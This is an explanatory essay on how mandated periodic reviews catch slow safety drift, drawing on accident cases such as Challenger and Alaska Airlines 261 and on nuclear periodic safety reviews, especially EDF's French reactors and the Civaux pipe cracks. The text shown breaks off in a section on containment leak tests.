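# Mandated periodic reassessment as a check on slow drift

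## What is slow drift, and why do alarms miss it?

A periodic reassessment is a mandatory full review of a plant, person, organization or law, held on a fixed date regardless of what has happened since the last one. Nuclear operators in many countries re-examine each plant about every ten years. Pilots and many doctors must renew time-limited approvals, and some legislatures write expiry dates into statutes so that legislators must vote to keep them. Much other oversight is event-triggered, meaning a review starts only after an accident, a complaint or a crossed threshold.

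Event-triggered review takes little work while nothing happens, and it directs investigators to places where something has visibly gone wrong. It is bad at catching slow drift, a gradual change for the worse in which each step is too small to set off an alarm or an inquiry. The case for periodic reassessment rests largely on the claim that reviews held on fixed dates will catch drift that triggers miss.

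Suppose a public laboratory can process 1,000 samples a day, and its ministry has set an alarm for any year in which capacity falls by 5% or more. If capacity falls by 3% a year, the alarm never goes off, because each year's fall is below the threshold. Yet capacity drops to 970 samples a day after one year, 941 after two and 737 after ten (0.97¹⁰ ≈ 0.74), a loss of 26%. At the same rate, it halves in about 23 years.

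The ministry could tighten the limit to 2%, but if the figures vary by 3% or 4% for ordinary reasons, the alarm will go off constantly and staff will learn to ignore it. It works better to keep the 5% limit and compare each year's capacity with the starting year's. The alarm then goes off in year two, when the total loss reaches 5.9%. Real cases are harder, since often nobody has kept the starting figure, or any figure.

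### How drift arises

*Risk management in a dynamic society* (Rasmussen, 1997) describes work as movement within a space bounded by economic failure, unacceptable workload, and the limit of safe performance. Managers push activity away from economic failure, while staff look for the least effort and so push it away from overload. Both pressures move work towards the safety limit. People also vary how they do their jobs from day to day, which Rasmussen compared to the Brownian movement of gas molecules. Under the two steady pressures, this random variation becomes a systematic migration towards the safety limit, even if nobody intends it.

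Hazardous industries use several overlapping safeguards, which helps to hide drift. When one safeguard lapses, the others still prevent an accident, so nobody notices. The safety margin left to one department then depends on how much of it other departments have used up. Rasmussen's example is the ferry Herald of Free Enterprise, which capsized at Zeebrugge in 1987. A shipyard had added heavy equipment, truck companies routinely overloaded their trucks, and passenger managers let too many people aboard. Operations managers had transferred the ship to Zeebrugge, where the berth required a different docking procedure, and they were pushing to save time. Each group was saving money or effort in its own area and could not see the state of the other groups' safeguards. Rasmussen thought that preventing the final mistake in such a case would achieve little, because another ordinary slip would probably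 trigger the accident later.

The sociologist Diane Vaughan studied people who did see the evidence. *The Challenger Launch Decision* (Vaughan, 2015; first published in 1996) describes how NASA came to accept damage to the O-rings, the seals in the space shuttle's booster rockets, before Challenger broke apart in 1986. Engineers applied a heat-resistant putty as an extra sealant, and NASA came to treat the problem as an acceptable risk because the shuttle kept returning, according to Columbia Magazine's *How the Challenger Disaster Became a Case Study*. Vaughan calls this the normalization of deviance. A sign of danger appeared, officials acknowledged it, engineers reviewed the evidence, officials accepted the risk, and the shuttle flew. The accepted risk then became the standard for the next round. Engineers and managers had come to share a view of the problem that allowed them to "carry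 on as if nothing was wrong", Vaughan writes in a passage quoted in Times Higher Education's *Risk in the rules*, although they kept meeting evidence to the contrary.

That history suggests that adding more reviews is not enough to catch slow drift. NASA held a review before every launch, but it did not compare the shuttle's condition with anything older than the previous acceptance.

Daily work can also drift away from the written rules. Snook, a US Army officer with a doctorate in organisational behaviour, investigated an incident in April 1994 in which two US Air Force F-15 fighters shot down two US Army Black Hawk helicopters over northern Iraq. Twenty-six people died, according to *Operation Provide Comfort* (1997), a review by the GAO, the investigative arm of the US Congress. An airborne radar aircraft was controlling both flights. Snook attributes the shootdown to practical drift,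 "the slow, steady uncoupling of practice from written procedure". People improvise when a procedure does not cover a situation, or they find a shortcut that saves work. If no harm follows, they repeat what they did, and it eventually becomes the unit's normal practice. An auditor who checks only the written rules will miss this drift because the rules have not changed.

In the case that Dekker, in *Why we need new accident models*, uses to explain "drift into failure", the written rules themselves moved. Alaska Airlines flight 261, an MD-80, crashed into the Pacific in 2000 after the trim system in its tail failed. A nut travelling along a threaded rod, the jackscrew, sets the angle of the horizontal tail. Without enough grease the nut's thread wears away, and once it has gone the pilots cannot control the aircraft's pitch. Douglas, the manufacturer, originally recommended greasing the assembly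 every 300 to 350 flight hours. The interval then grew as follows:

| Year | Greasing interval (flight hours) | Increase over the step before |
|---|---|---|
| Mid-1960s | 300–350 | – |
| 1985 | 700 | 100–133% |
| 1987 | 1,000 | 43% |
| 1991 | 1,200 | 20% |
| 1994 | 1,600 | 33% |
| 1996 | about 2,550 | 59% |

These steps were not tiny, but they set off no alarm because nobody had put one on the interval and because each extension looked modest compared with the norm at the time. Several extensions happened indirectly, when the airline spaced out a package of checks that included the greasing. The 1996 change moved the task to a card that specified every eight months with no limit in flight hours, so anyone comparing it with Douglas's figure had to convert it first.

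The interval between separate checks for thread wear grew in the same way, from 2,500 hours to about 9,550, although the recommended interval was 3,600. The regulator agreed to this. At the aircraft's last wear check, in 1997, the play between nut and screw was at the permitted limit of 0.040 inch. Mechanics measured again some days later, got a lower reading and released the aircraft without replacing any parts.

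Dekker also uses the case to explain why incident reports miss drift. A reporting system depends on somebody noticing a departure from normal, and here what counted as normal had changed. Before 1985 a mechanic might have reported a wear check that came later than 2,500 hours. By 1996 the same delay was the approved schedule, so there was nothing to report. Mechanics greased the jackscrew outdoors at night, standing in the basket of a lift truck and reaching through access panels that barely fit one hand. The mechanic who last greased it on the accident aircraft had started wearing a head lamp. Investigators later found these conditions remarkable, but the mechanics saw them as part of the job.

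Sometimes people notice slow drift and still do not act. *Hiding in Plain Sight* (Boin, Ekengren and Rhinard, 2020) uses the term creeping crisis for a threat to widely shared values or vital systems that develops over time, is foreshadowed by smaller events, and gets patchy attention and an inadequate response. The paper distinguishes the growth of the threat from the growth of attention to it. For example, experts warned for years about the power of Dutch drug gangs, but politicians made it a priority only after the lawyer Derk Wiersum was murdered in Amsterdam in September 2019. The paper adds that dealing well with an early symptom can make matters worse, because attention fades while the threat keeps growing. The jackscrew does not fit this pattern, since hardly anyone was worried about it. But where people have already noticed a creeping crisis, a better alarm would add little.

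### Does anyone see drift before the accident?

One objection to this literature is that its cases, including the ferry, the shuttle, the helicopters and the MD-80, were chosen because they ended in disaster. Organisations adjust how they work all the time, mostly without harm, and writers single out as "drift" the adjustments that preceded a crash. When Alaska Airlines lengthened the interval between its routine checks, the change applied to every task in them, but people remember the jackscrew. Dekker concedes much of this. He argues that all open systems drift continually within their safety limits, and that a particular decision can be tied to the eventual risk only in hindsight. If every system drifts, we cannot tell whether one will fail by observing that it is drifting.

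One reply comes from *Modeling Rasmussen's Dynamic Modeling Problem*, which describes a computer model of an organisation under pressure to improve its performance. The simulated organisation moves towards the safety boundary much as Rasmussen described, so the mechanism can be shown without knowing how a particular case ended. This is fairly weak support, though, because a model built on Rasmussen's assumptions shows that they are consistent with each other, but not how often real organisations behave that way.

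Mechanics had been measuring wear on the jackscrew directly, in thousandths of an inch, for years before the crash. No one required them to record or track the results, and the manufacturer had expressed no interest in seeing them. A file of successive readings could have shown how fast the threads were wearing, even to someone who had no idea an accident was coming. Reviewers can track other quantities the same way, by comparing today's figure with a fixed earlier one and requiring someone to justify the difference. This will also flag many harmless changes, which takes time and erodes goodwill, and reviewers will still need judgement to decide which changes are for the worse.

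### The four parts of a periodic reassessment

A review designed to catch drift needs a fixed date, a scope that covers the whole system, a standard other than last year's state, and a consequence if the result is bad.

A review scheduled by date begins even if nobody is worried and no incident has crossed a threshold. But it does nothing about the pressures that produce drift, which resume when the review ends. Rasmussen held that safety campaigns work only while they push continuously against those pressures, and he preferred to make the limits of safe operation visible to the people doing the work.

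Reviews need to cover the whole system to catch failures like Zeebrugge, where each department could have passed an inspection of its own decisions while the ship as a whole lost its safety margin. The International Atomic Energy Agency gives the same reason for reviewing nuclear plants as a whole in its draft guide, *Periodic Safety Review of Nuclear Power Plants*. Routine reviews, and special reviews after major events, remain the primary means of ensuring safety, but the agency considers them generally not comprehensive enough. It wants a full review to detect, among other things, the cumulative effect of many separate modifications.

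An independent reference counters the normalization of deviance. Reviewers can compare the present state with the last review, the original design or today's standards. In the laboratory example, even a comparison with the last review would help, since after ten years it would show the whole 26% change. But if the reviewers then accept 737 samples a day as the new normal, they repeat NASA's mistake more slowly. The original design is a firmer reference, though it can be wrong. Within a year of the first flights of the DC-9, the MD-80's predecessor, Douglas was receiving reports of thread wear well beyond its predictions. The IAEA draft calls for a comparison with current standards and operating practices, which a plant can fall short of even if it hasn't changed.

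A recent accident shows why a scheduled review needs a consequence. On 29 January 2025 an airliner and a US Army helicopter collided near Reagan National Airport in Washington, killing all 67 people aboard the two aircraft, according to AVweb's *NTSB DCA midair collision was preventable*. The NTSB (2026), the US accident investigation board, criticised the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) and the army for a lack of proactive data sharing and analysis. In its statement of probable cause, it cited the FAA's placement of a helicopter route close to a runway approach, its failure to review such routes regularly, and its failure to act on recommendations to reduce the risk of a collision. The board was writing in hindsight too, and the danger may have been the same for years rather than growing. Still, a scheduled review would have fixed only the failure to review the routes. The FAA already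 had recommendations, and another report that it was free to set aside might have changed nothing.

### Three forms and their defaults

The IAEA's *Periodic Safety Review for Nuclear Power Plants* (2013) defines a periodic safety review (PSR) as a comprehensive review of all important aspects of a nuclear plant's safety, typically carried out every ten years. The operator does the review and the national regulator checks the result.

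Recertification is the renewal of a time-limited approval after a new test or inspection shows that the person, product or machine still meets the standard.

A sunset clause ends a law, power or agency on a set date unless the legislature renews it. Supporters must therefore win a majority again to keep it, whereas without the clause opponents would need a majority to repeal it.

These forms differ most in what happens if nobody acts. An approval that needs recertification lapses, and the holder must stop the work it covers. A law with a sunset clause expires. For a nuclear plant, the outcome depends on the country. WENRA's *Periodic Safety Review process for Nuclear Power Plants* (2025), a statement by western European nuclear regulators, describes the PSR as a self-assessment by the licensee. In some countries it informs a decision on renewing the licence or on long-term operation. In others,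 the regulator reviews the results as part of its ordinary oversight without making a separate decision, and the plant keeps running unless the regulator steps in.

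## What happens in a nuclear plant's ten-year safety review?

In a periodic safety review (PSR), the operator of a nuclear plant assesses whether the plant can run safely for roughly another ten years. The operator must also determine how far the plant falls short of current standards, what to improve and by when, and whether the safety documents still match the plant. The IAEA is revising its 2013 guide to these reviews, chiefly the parts on safety factors, the global assessment and running plants past their planned lifetime. In March 2026 it was still working through member states' comments on the draft and had not yet replaced the 2013 guide.

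The IAEA's guides are advisory, and the duty to carry out a PSR comes from law or from the operator's licence. The EU's nuclear safety directive, as amended in 2014, requires operators to reassess each installation at least every ten years under the regulator's control. They must check that the plant complies with its design basis (the conditions and hazards its designers planned for) and look for further improvements in the light of ageing, operating experience, research and newer international standards. In the UK, Licence Condition 15 requires the operator of every licensed nuclear site to review and reassess its safety cases (the documented arguments that the site is safe) periodically and systematically. The condition sets no interval, though British operators generally work to ten years. Some countries, including the United States, rely on continuous oversight instead, which the IAEA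 accepts if it meets the same aims.

### Agreeing the terms

The IAEA divides a PSR into four phases: preparation, the operator's review, the regulator's review, and agreement on a final plan of improvements. Together they should take no more than three years, and normally less from the second PSR onwards. The engineering work that follows is not part of the review and can take much longer.

The operator first writes a basis document, which the regulator must agree to before the review starts. It sets out the review's scope, timetable and methods, the standards the plant has to meet, and how reviewers will sort their findings.

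The standards used in a review largely determine what it can find. The IAEA wants reviewers to compare the plant with both its licence and today's standards. Comparing it with the licence shows where it has deteriorated or departed from its own rules. But a plant that opened in 1985 might comply fully with its original licence and still have weaker flood defences than a regulator would accept in a new plant.

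However, the operator and regulator partly negotiate what counts as "today's standards". The IAEA defines them as the latest versions that apply to the plant, taking into account national rules and the licensing basis that the operator and regulator have agreed. Reviewers can add a standard later if it proves important, but they will mostly work from the agreed list, so a regulator who accepts a short list at this stage limits the result.

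The basis document also sets a cut-off date, after which reviewers ignore new standards and new information, so that all the teams describe the plant as of the same date. This means the information may be nearly three years old when the review ends. The operator still has to deal at once with anything that poses an immediate and significant risk.

If the regulator has ever exempted the plant from a requirement, reviewers must list the exemption and assess it again. They cannot count the earlier acceptance as evidence that the risk is still acceptable. This rule directly addresses the habit that led NASA to accept O-ring damage.

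### The 14 safety factors

The operator then splits the work among teams, which review 14 subject areas, or safety factors, largely in parallel. The IAEA sorts them into five groups:

| Group | Safety factor | What reviewers look at |
|---|---|---|
| The plant | 1. Plant design | The design and its documents, compared with current codes |
| | 2. Actual condition | The present state of structures and equipment, and the supply of spare parts |
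| | 3. Equipment qualification | Evidence that equipment will work when needed, including in an accident |
| | 4. Ageing | Whether the operator identifies and controls the effects of age |
| Safety analysis | 5. Deterministic safety analysis | Calculations of how the plant copes with a fixed set of accidents |
| | 6. Probabilistic safety assessment | Estimates of how likely various combinations of failures are |
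| | 7. Hazard analysis | Fire, flood, earthquake and other hazards, including the effects of climate change |
| Performance and experience | 8. Safety performance | The plant's own incidents, near misses, radiation doses and waste |
| | 9. Feedback of operating experience | Lessons from other plants and from research |
| Management | 10. Organization, the management system and safety culture | Leadership, resources, staffing and attitudes to safety |
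| | 11. Operational limits and procedures | Whether the rules for running the plant are adequate and staff follow them |
| | 12. Human factors | Competence, training, working hours and control-room design |
| | 13. Emergency planning | Plans, equipment, exercises and links with local authorities |
| Environment | 14. Radiological impact | Releases and public exposure in normal operation |

Some reviewers work at their desks, comparing the plant with each clause of the relevant design standards. Others walk through the buildings to check whether the equipment matches the records. At an older plant's first PSR, the equipment often doesn't match them, or nobody can find a full record of the original design basis and the operator has to reconstruct it.

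Several of the checks look for slow drift. If the operator has modified the plant many times, the design team has to add up the effects, for instance on the electrical supply or on the demand for cooling water after a shutdown. The safety performance team summarises each year since the last PSR and looks for a decline, using the previous PSR's results to find trends that span more than one interval. For radiation around the site, reviewers compare current readings with those taken before the plant started up or with values from the last PSR.

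It is important that the review covers organization, staffing and safety culture, because a plant's people change as well as its machines. Reviewers ask whether managers have assessed the cumulative effect of reorganisations, whether the plant is keeping the knowledge it needs, and whether it has planned for retirements. They may interview staff at every level, including contractors. An operator will find it hard to be objective about its own managers and employees, so the IAEA suggests bringing in independent specialists for these factors, but leaves the choice to the operator.

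Much of the IAEA's checklist for this area is about whether arrangements exist. A plant could have a succession policy, a training programme and a statement that safety comes before production, and still be losing the people who know how it behaves. Interviews and training records may reveal this, but reviewers can't assess safety culture as reliably as they can measure the thickness of a pipe wall.

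### Deviations, and what is "reasonably practicable"

Each team reports positive findings, called strengths, and negative findings, called deviations. A deviation can be a failure to meet current standards or the plant's licence, or a mismatch between what staff do and what the plant's own documents prescribe. Such mismatches include the practical drift that Snook described.

The operator must act immediately to correct a breach of the licensing basis, even if the PSR is still under way. If the plant meets its licence but falls short of newer standards, the operator only has to make improvements that are reasonably practicable. In British safety law, that phrase roughly means that a duty-holder must reduce a risk unless the cost would be grossly disproportionate to the benefit. The IAEA lets operators use cost-benefit analysis to set priorities and tells them to consider how many years of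 operation remain. Suppose a €30 million improvement brings safety benefits worth €2 million a year. The benefits total €40 million over 20 years but only €10 million over five. The same weakness may therefore justify the work at one plant but not at another that is close to retirement.

Some limit of this kind is hard to avoid. No one can move an existing plant's buildings further apart, and requiring full compliance with every new standard would close most old plants at their first PSR. But the limit also means that a plant can pass its review with known weaknesses, and how much weakness it may keep depends on a judgement about money.

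The operator sorts its deviations into three classes, and has to justify its choices to the regulator:

- If no reasonably practicable improvement exists, the operator records why and comes back to the problem later.
- If an improvement exists but the operator considers it unnecessary, it records the reason and closes the finding.
- If an improvement is necessary, the operator ranks it by its importance to safety and puts it in the plan.

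Reviewers could easily miss slow drift among the closed findings if they judged each deviation only on its own, so the IAEA adds another step before the operator reaches a conclusion about the plant.

### The global assessment

The global assessment combines the findings from all 14 safety factors into one judgement of whether the plant is fit to keep running. The team includes some people who worked on the factor reviews and some who did not. They look for gaps and overlaps between the reports, and check whether the plant still has several independent layers of protection. They also consider whether deviations that are acceptable separately are acceptable together. According to the IAEA, a group of related deviations can indicate a deficiency that no review of a single factor has identified.

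In a hypothetical plant, an emergency generator can supply 5,000 kW if the grid fails. At the last PSR the equipment connected to it needed 4,400 kW, which left 600 kW to spare. Over the next nine years the operator makes six modifications, including an extra pump and stronger ventilation. The six add 80, 90, 100, 110, 130 and 140 kW to the load. Each time, an engineer compares the addition with the 600 kW in the last PSR, finds that it uses less than a quarter of the spare capacity, and approves it. Nobody updates the 600 kW figure. The additions total 650 kW, so the generator is now 50 kW short.

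At the next PSR the plant design team adds up the modifications and finds the shortfall, but isn't very worried. The generator can carry a small overload for 30 minutes, and operators have a written procedure for switching off a large fan before then. Experienced crews need about 15 minutes to do it. The team records a deviation, notes that the procedure compensates for it, and recommends no improvement.

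Meanwhile, the human factors team looks at the control room. Nine of the 20 most experienced operators have retired since the last PSR. Their replacements are all qualified and every shift is full. In the simulator, the newer crews take about 35 minutes to do manual tasks they rarely practise, including switching off the fan. The team treats this as a minor training point because it assumes automatic systems deal with anything urgent.

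The global assessment team compares the two reports and sees that a newer crew may need 35 minutes to reduce the load, while the generator may shut down after 30. Together, the two minor findings amount to a serious problem, because the generator could shut down too early if the grid failed while a newer crew was on shift. The operator could fit an automatic switch or a larger generator, or drill the crews until they are fast enough. Drilling is the cheapest option, but the plant would still depend on the skill it has just lost.

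Routine oversight would have had trouble finding this, because engineers had approved each modification correctly under their own rule and the personnel department had filled every vacancy. Still, the example favors the method, because the design team wrote down the 30-minute limit. If it had written only "covered by procedure", the assessors would have had two small findings and no obvious reason to connect them. The IAEA asks review teams to discuss such links with each other as soon as they notice them, so the global assessment should be a second chance to make the connection.

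The design team was also following accepted practice. The IAEA expressly allows a strength in one safety factor to compensate for a weakness in another. In its example, operators with good procedures make up for automatic protection that the plant lacks. This is sensible as long as somebody keeps checking the strength. If the operators later lose their skill, the original weakness matters again, even though the equipment has not changed.

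After the global assessment, the operator ranks the remaining deviations. Engineers can estimate how often a faulty pump would contribute to an accident and how bad the release would be, but they have no comparable calculation for a loss of experienced staff. The IAEA tells operators to devise other criteria for such cases and not to base decisions on numbers alone. Even so, managers probably favor problems with a number attached when they divide up a limited budget.

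### The regulator's decision

The operator submits its reports with a plan that sets a date and the necessary resources for each improvement. The regulator reviews them and may repeat important calculations with different computer programs. It then writes its own report on whether the PSR and the proposed improvements and dates are adequate. The two sides meet, sometimes repeatedly, until they agree on a revised plan, and the regulator takes whatever licensing action national law provides for. If a risk is unacceptable, the IAEA says the operator should stop the activities concerned until it has made the modification or put adequate interim measures in place.

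The operator therefore does most of the review, which has the advantage that its engineers know the plant and will have to live with the results. WENRA wants the operator to stay fully responsible, and warns that bringing public participation into the regulator's routine examination of PSRs could change the purpose of a PSR. But a regulator with few experts would depend heavily on what the operator chose to report. How well the arrangement works depends on how much checking the regulator can do, and some figures are available for France.

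### France: one review for twenty reactors, then one for each

French nuclear licences have no end date, so the ten-year review is the main occasion for deciding whether and how a reactor may continue operating. Under the Environment Code, the review aims to check that the plant conforms to its safety rules and to reassess its safety, according to an inspection letter from the French nuclear regulator, ASNR (2026). ASNR began work in January 2025, when the government merged the previous regulator, ASN, with most of its technical support institute, IRSN.

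EDF, which operates the country's power reactors, built them in series. The company can therefore study what reactors of one type have in common before it examines each of them. The current round for the 20 reactors of 1,300 megawatts (MWe) is their fourth, and it determines the conditions for running them past 40 years. As the IAEA's *Use of Periodic Safety Review for Long Term Operation* explains, the third or fourth PSR is typically the one that has to deal with operation beyond a plant's planned life. ASNR and its annual report give this timetable for the 1,300 MWe reactors:

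| Step | Date |
|---|---|
| The regulator accepts EDF's objectives, with additions | 2019 |
| The regulator analyses EDF's common studies | 2021–2024 |
| Decision on the conditions for all 20 reactors | 1 July 2025 |
| Ten-yearly outages, one reactor at a time | 2026–2034 |
| EDF's concluding report on each reactor | 2027–2035 |
| Last improvements on the final reactors | Up to 2040 |

In the generic phase, almost 160 IRSN engineers and researchers spent more than 180,000 hours over five years checking EDF's studies. That comes to about 9,000 hours per reactor, not counting the individual reviews that followed or EDF's own work. Few regulators could put that much work into a single plant of an unusual design. The drawback of the generic approach is that an error in the common studies could affect all 20 reactors.

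In its July 2025 decision, ASNR concluded that EDF's plans, together with further measures ASNR imposed, should allow the reactors to run for the ten years after their fourth review. EDF will add a system that removes heat from the reactor building after a core meltdown, so that operators don't have to release radioactive gas to lower the pressure. It will also install equipment to spread and flood molten fuel before the fuel can burn through the floor. ASNR judged this insufficient and required EDF to thicken the concrete under the reactor as well.

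The review compared the older reactors with the EPR, the newer type of reactor at Flamanville, and the comparison shows the limits of what is "reasonably practicable". The older reactors will come closer to the EPR's level of safety but will not reach it. The EPR has a better building layout, a better protected fuel pool and more safety systems for handling accidents, and ASNR regards these differences as difficult to change.

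The July decision left the future of each reactor to be decided separately. For example, EDF argued that the steel vessels holding the fuel, which cannot be replaced, will not suddenly rupture in the next ten years, but the inspection of each vessel must confirm this. EDF does these inspections during the reactor's ten-yearly outage, when it also makes the most important modifications, and afterwards it submits a concluding report. According to ASN, the next step for any reactor past its 35th year is a public inquiry. ASN then rules on the reactor, adding requirements if necessary, and EDF submits a progress report five years later. The regulator therefore rules on each reactor after EDF has already done much of the work.

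EDF cannot fit all the improvements into the outage, and has up to six more years to finish the rest. At the Cattenom plant, it will make 254 modifications to each reactor, compared with 152 in the previous review, according to the local information committee's newsletter, *Lettre d'info* (Commission Locale d'Information de Cattenom, 2026). The IAEA wants operators to finish most improvements well before the next PSR. If EDF takes the full six years, it will finish about four years before that review.

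The programme for the older 900 MWe reactors has already run into this difficulty. In October 2023 EDF asked ASN to postpone some of the deadlines it had set in 2021. EDF cited technical problems, corrosion cracks found in auxiliary pipes, the grid's needs in winter, and a pile-up of reviews that was overloading its engineers. ASNR says EDF must shut a reactor down if it cannot meet a requirement for technical or economic reasons. That is a much stronger sanction than an unfavourable report, but a regulator would find it hard to close several reactors at once over late modifications when the grid needs their power.

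According to ASNR, 25 of the 56 reactors in operation at the start of 2026 (excluding the new one at Flamanville) were more than 40 years old. By then, EDF had started or completed the fourth ten-yearly outage at 25 of its 32 900 MWe reactors. The first such outage at a 1,300 MWe reactor began at Paluel in January 2026, and in July inspectors were checking how EDF was introducing the new safety rules there. Paluel 1 had started up in May 1984, so it was more than 41 years old when the outage began. EDF counts the ten years from the previous review, not from start-up. ASNR considers that the fourth reviews are going smoothly, but it wants EDF to prepare maintenance work better.

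The fifth round, which begins in 2029 with the oldest 900 MWe reactor, will be narrower than the fourth. Because the fourth review led to such large changes, ASNR does not plan to have every hazard and environmental impact reassessed. Reviewers will concentrate on whether the reactors still conform to their rules, on ageing and on climate change. The IAEA likewise advises operators to focus later PSRs on what has changed, provided they ask explicitly whether the earlier conclusions still hold. This saves a lot of work, but if the fourth review misjudged a hazard that the fifth leaves out, the mistake could go uncorrected for another ten years.

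## Have nuclear reviews caught what routine oversight missed?

Scheduled work at nuclear plants has uncovered serious defects that nobody had noticed in daily operation. But French ten-yearly outages combine physical inspections with work arising from the periodic safety review (PSR), so a crack found by ultrasonic testing during an outage isn't necessarily a result of the PSR. This distinction matters for the best-known French find, at Civaux in western France.

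### The cracks at Civaux

Civaux 1 began its second ten-yearly outage on 21 August 2021. Technicians used ultrasound to check welds in the safety injection system for thermal fatigue, or cracking caused by repeated temperature changes. The system pumps borated water into the reactor's cooling circuit if that circuit breaks. On 21 October EDF reported suspicious echoes near welds on the pipe elbows, according to ASN's *Stress corrosion phenomenon detected on Civaux 1 and 2, Chooz B2* (2022). EDF at first assumed that thermal fatigue had caused the echoes. It cut out the affected sections and sent them to a laboratory, which identified stress corrosion, or cracking caused by mechanical stress and a corrosive environment acting together.

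Engineers knew that stress corrosion could attack stainless steel, but they did not expect it in these pipes. In France they had seen it only between isolation valves, where the water chemistry can differ. Simon (2024), in *Stress Corrosion Cracking in French Reactors*, a presentation by the head of ASN's pressure vessels division, describes the first cracks as "accidentally discovered". (The presentation places the find in the third ten-yearly inspection. This seems to be a slip, since EDF (2022) dates the first to 2011 and ASN's notices from the time call this one the second.)

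The discovery was only partly accidental. EDF had planned to test that weld during that outage, and would have done so however well the reactor was running. But EDF chose the weld because it was prone to thermal fatigue (EDF, 2025). If engineers had thought it safe from thermal fatigue, technicians might not have tested it.

The ultrasonic method was also poorly suited to finding stress corrosion. ASN warned that inspectors using it may have dismissed real cracks as spurious signals. At Chooz, which has two reactors of the same type, inspectors had classed echoes from earlier ten-yearly checks as spurious, but EDF found stress corrosion when it looked again. At Civaux 1, the 2011 inspection had found no defect, though the cracks may not have existed then. The inspections shared a blind spot, a kind of defect that every review misses for the same reason, and repeating the same test every ten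 years would not have reliably removed it.

### What the follow-up found

EDF shut down Civaux 2 in November 2021 and both Chooz reactors in December. Meanwhile, inspectors at Penly 1, a 1,300 MWe reactor of a different design, found the same kind of cracking during its third ten-yearly outage. EDF then reread 72 inspection records from the latest ten-yearly outages of its 56 reactors and chose six reactors for early re-inspection. According to EDF (2022), the company tried an adapted ultrasonic method but dropped it because it gave false positives. It began using a better one later that year.

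By February 2024, EDF had carried out 972 weld inspections and found 54 cracks deeper than 2 mm. According to Simon, a crack could threaten the pipe at a depth of around 5 to 7 mm. Most of the cracks were less than 6 mm deep, but one at Penly 1 reached 23 mm into a 27 mm wall and extended around about a quarter of the pipe. EDF found it in early 2023 when it analysed a section it had already cut out. Nuclear Engineering International reports that builders had repaired that weld twice during construction. ASN concluded that the pipe's strength could no longer be demonstrated, and rated the event at level 2 on the seven-level international scale for nuclear events.

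EDF therefore found most of these cracks, including the deepest, in an investigation triggered by the first evidence from scheduled inspections at Civaux and Penly. It searched much more thoroughly than it would have in an ordinary outage. Without the scheduled inspections, the first sign of cracking might have been a leak.

According to *Detection of cracks in pipes of the emergency core cooling system* (December 2021), a note by the technical institute IRSN now published by ASNR, the intact part of the safety injection system could have handled a break in one pipe, but if several had broken together, the operators might have been unable to cool the core. An earthquake could stress several pipes at once, as could the safety injection system itself when it sent cold water into hot pipes. EDF and the authorities maintained that backup systems would have kept the reactor cool if the faulty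 piping had failed.

The discovery was extremely expensive. EDF's nuclear output fell from 360.7 TWh in 2021 to 279 TWh in 2022, the lowest since 1992, and at one point only 25 of its 56 reactors were running. The grid company RTE calculated that stress corrosion kept an average of 10.2 GW out of service in 2022, almost as much as planned maintenance did (10.5 GW). Over a full year at full power, 10.2 GW would produce about 89 TWh, so the cracks probably caused a loss of roughly that size. Nuclear Engineering International attributes the whole 81.7 TWh fall in output to the cracks, which oversimplifies, since other outages also affected both years. EDF had to buy replacement electricity at very high prices, at an estimated cost of €29 billion.

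The inspections are still going on. ASNR's *Les centrales nucléaires d’EDF* (2026), a chapter of the regulator's annual report, counts more than 1,200 inspected welds in the two affected systems and more than 80 cracks deeper than 2 mm. *Auxiliary Piping Stress Corrosion Cracking Operating Experience Focus Group and Industry Coordination* (Thomas, 2026), an American industry presentation that uses EDF's data, gives a wider count of over 1,600 welds examined by the end of 2025 and over 230 stress corrosion flaws found, about 60% of them less than 2 mm deep. The other 40% would be about 92 flaws, which agrees fairly well with ASNR's count. EDF has replaced all the lines it considers susceptible, and ASNR planned to rule on its long-term inspection strategy in autumn 2026.

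Replacing the pipes did not end the problem. In 2025, during an ordinary refuelling outage at Civaux 2, inspectors found one stress corrosion flaw and one thermal fatigue flaw, each up to 2.6 mm deep, in welds that EDF had replaced in 2022. EDF now thinks that stress corrosion can start within two years under the worst conditions and then grow by about 1 mm a year. At that rate, a crack could reach the critical depth of 5 to 7 mm some seven to nine years after the weld went into service, before the next ten-yearly inspection. Many cracks may slow before then, because stresses left by welding can hold them back at about a quarter of the wall's thickness. Even so, EDF now sets inspection frequency separately for each line.

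ASNR considers the situation under control. In January 2026 its president, Pierre-Marie Abadie, said that stress corrosion would be part of the plants' life and that inspectors would keep finding it, according to Révolution Énergétique's *Nucléaire : la corrosion sous contrainte n’est plus un problème selon l’ASNR*.

### Does the inspection or the review deserve the credit?

The physical inspection deserves the credit for the discovery at Civaux. According to IRSN's note, EDF tested the welds under its preventive maintenance programme. Some countries require such a programme without requiring a PSR. American operators, for example, inspect welds in ten-year cycles without doing PSRs.

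The PSR could in principle have found the problem, since ageing is one of its 14 safety factors. But reviewers of ageing mostly check whether the operator is controlling the expected kinds of damage. Nobody expected stress corrosion in these pipes, so a well-run programme against thermal fatigue could have satisfied them.

ASNR views the PSR more favorably. At each review, EDF adds investigations to its routine monitoring to look for damage it has no particular reason to expect, and ASNR says the cracks found since 2021 confirm the value of these extra checks. The cracks do show that unexpected damage occurs, which is why such checks are needed. But technicians found the first crack at Civaux on a weld from the routine inspection list, so the case isn't evidence that the extra checks work. Better evidence would be a defect that an extra check found in a pipe nobody suspected.

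The written part of the PSR has achieved more in other cases. Some cast steel parts in a reactor's cooling circuit lose toughness over years at high temperature, which makes them more likely to tear if they contain a flaw. At each PSR, EDF therefore has to justify keeping cast elbows in service. It has also analysed cast nozzles, the stubs where other pipes join the circuit, in a similar way. Some nozzles at Paluel 1 and 2 and Saint-Alban 1 had lost so much toughness that EDF scheduled their replacement.

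An inspector looking for cracks could easily miss this kind of decline, because a part can lose toughness without cracking. Engineers have to calculate how large a flaw the part could tolerate from what they know about the steel, its temperature and its years of service. Having to justify the part again every ten years makes somebody do that calculation, although a regulator could also demand it outside a periodic safety review.

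The reactor vessel at Penly 1 is a less settled example. Neutrons gradually make the vessel's steel brittle, and EDF uses a general formula to predict how fast. Monitoring indicates that this vessel is becoming brittle faster than the formula predicts. In 2025 ASNR concluded that the vessels of the 1,300 MWe reactors could run until their fifth ten-yearly outages, but it asked for more evidence about Penly 1 before its fourth, due in 2031. The data came from the monitoring programme, and the PSR provided an occasion to compare them with the prediction and a deadline for EDF to explain the difference. This is how a review is supposed to catch slow drift, but it is still unclear whether the vessel has lost enough strength to matter.

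### A clearer case of drift

The French containment tests are a more convincing success than Civaux. The containment, the concrete building around the reactor, has to hold in radioactive gas after an accident. On the 1,300 MWe reactors it has two walls. French rules require EDF to raise the pressure inside the inner wall and measure how much air escapes, both at the end of construction and at each ten-yearly outage.

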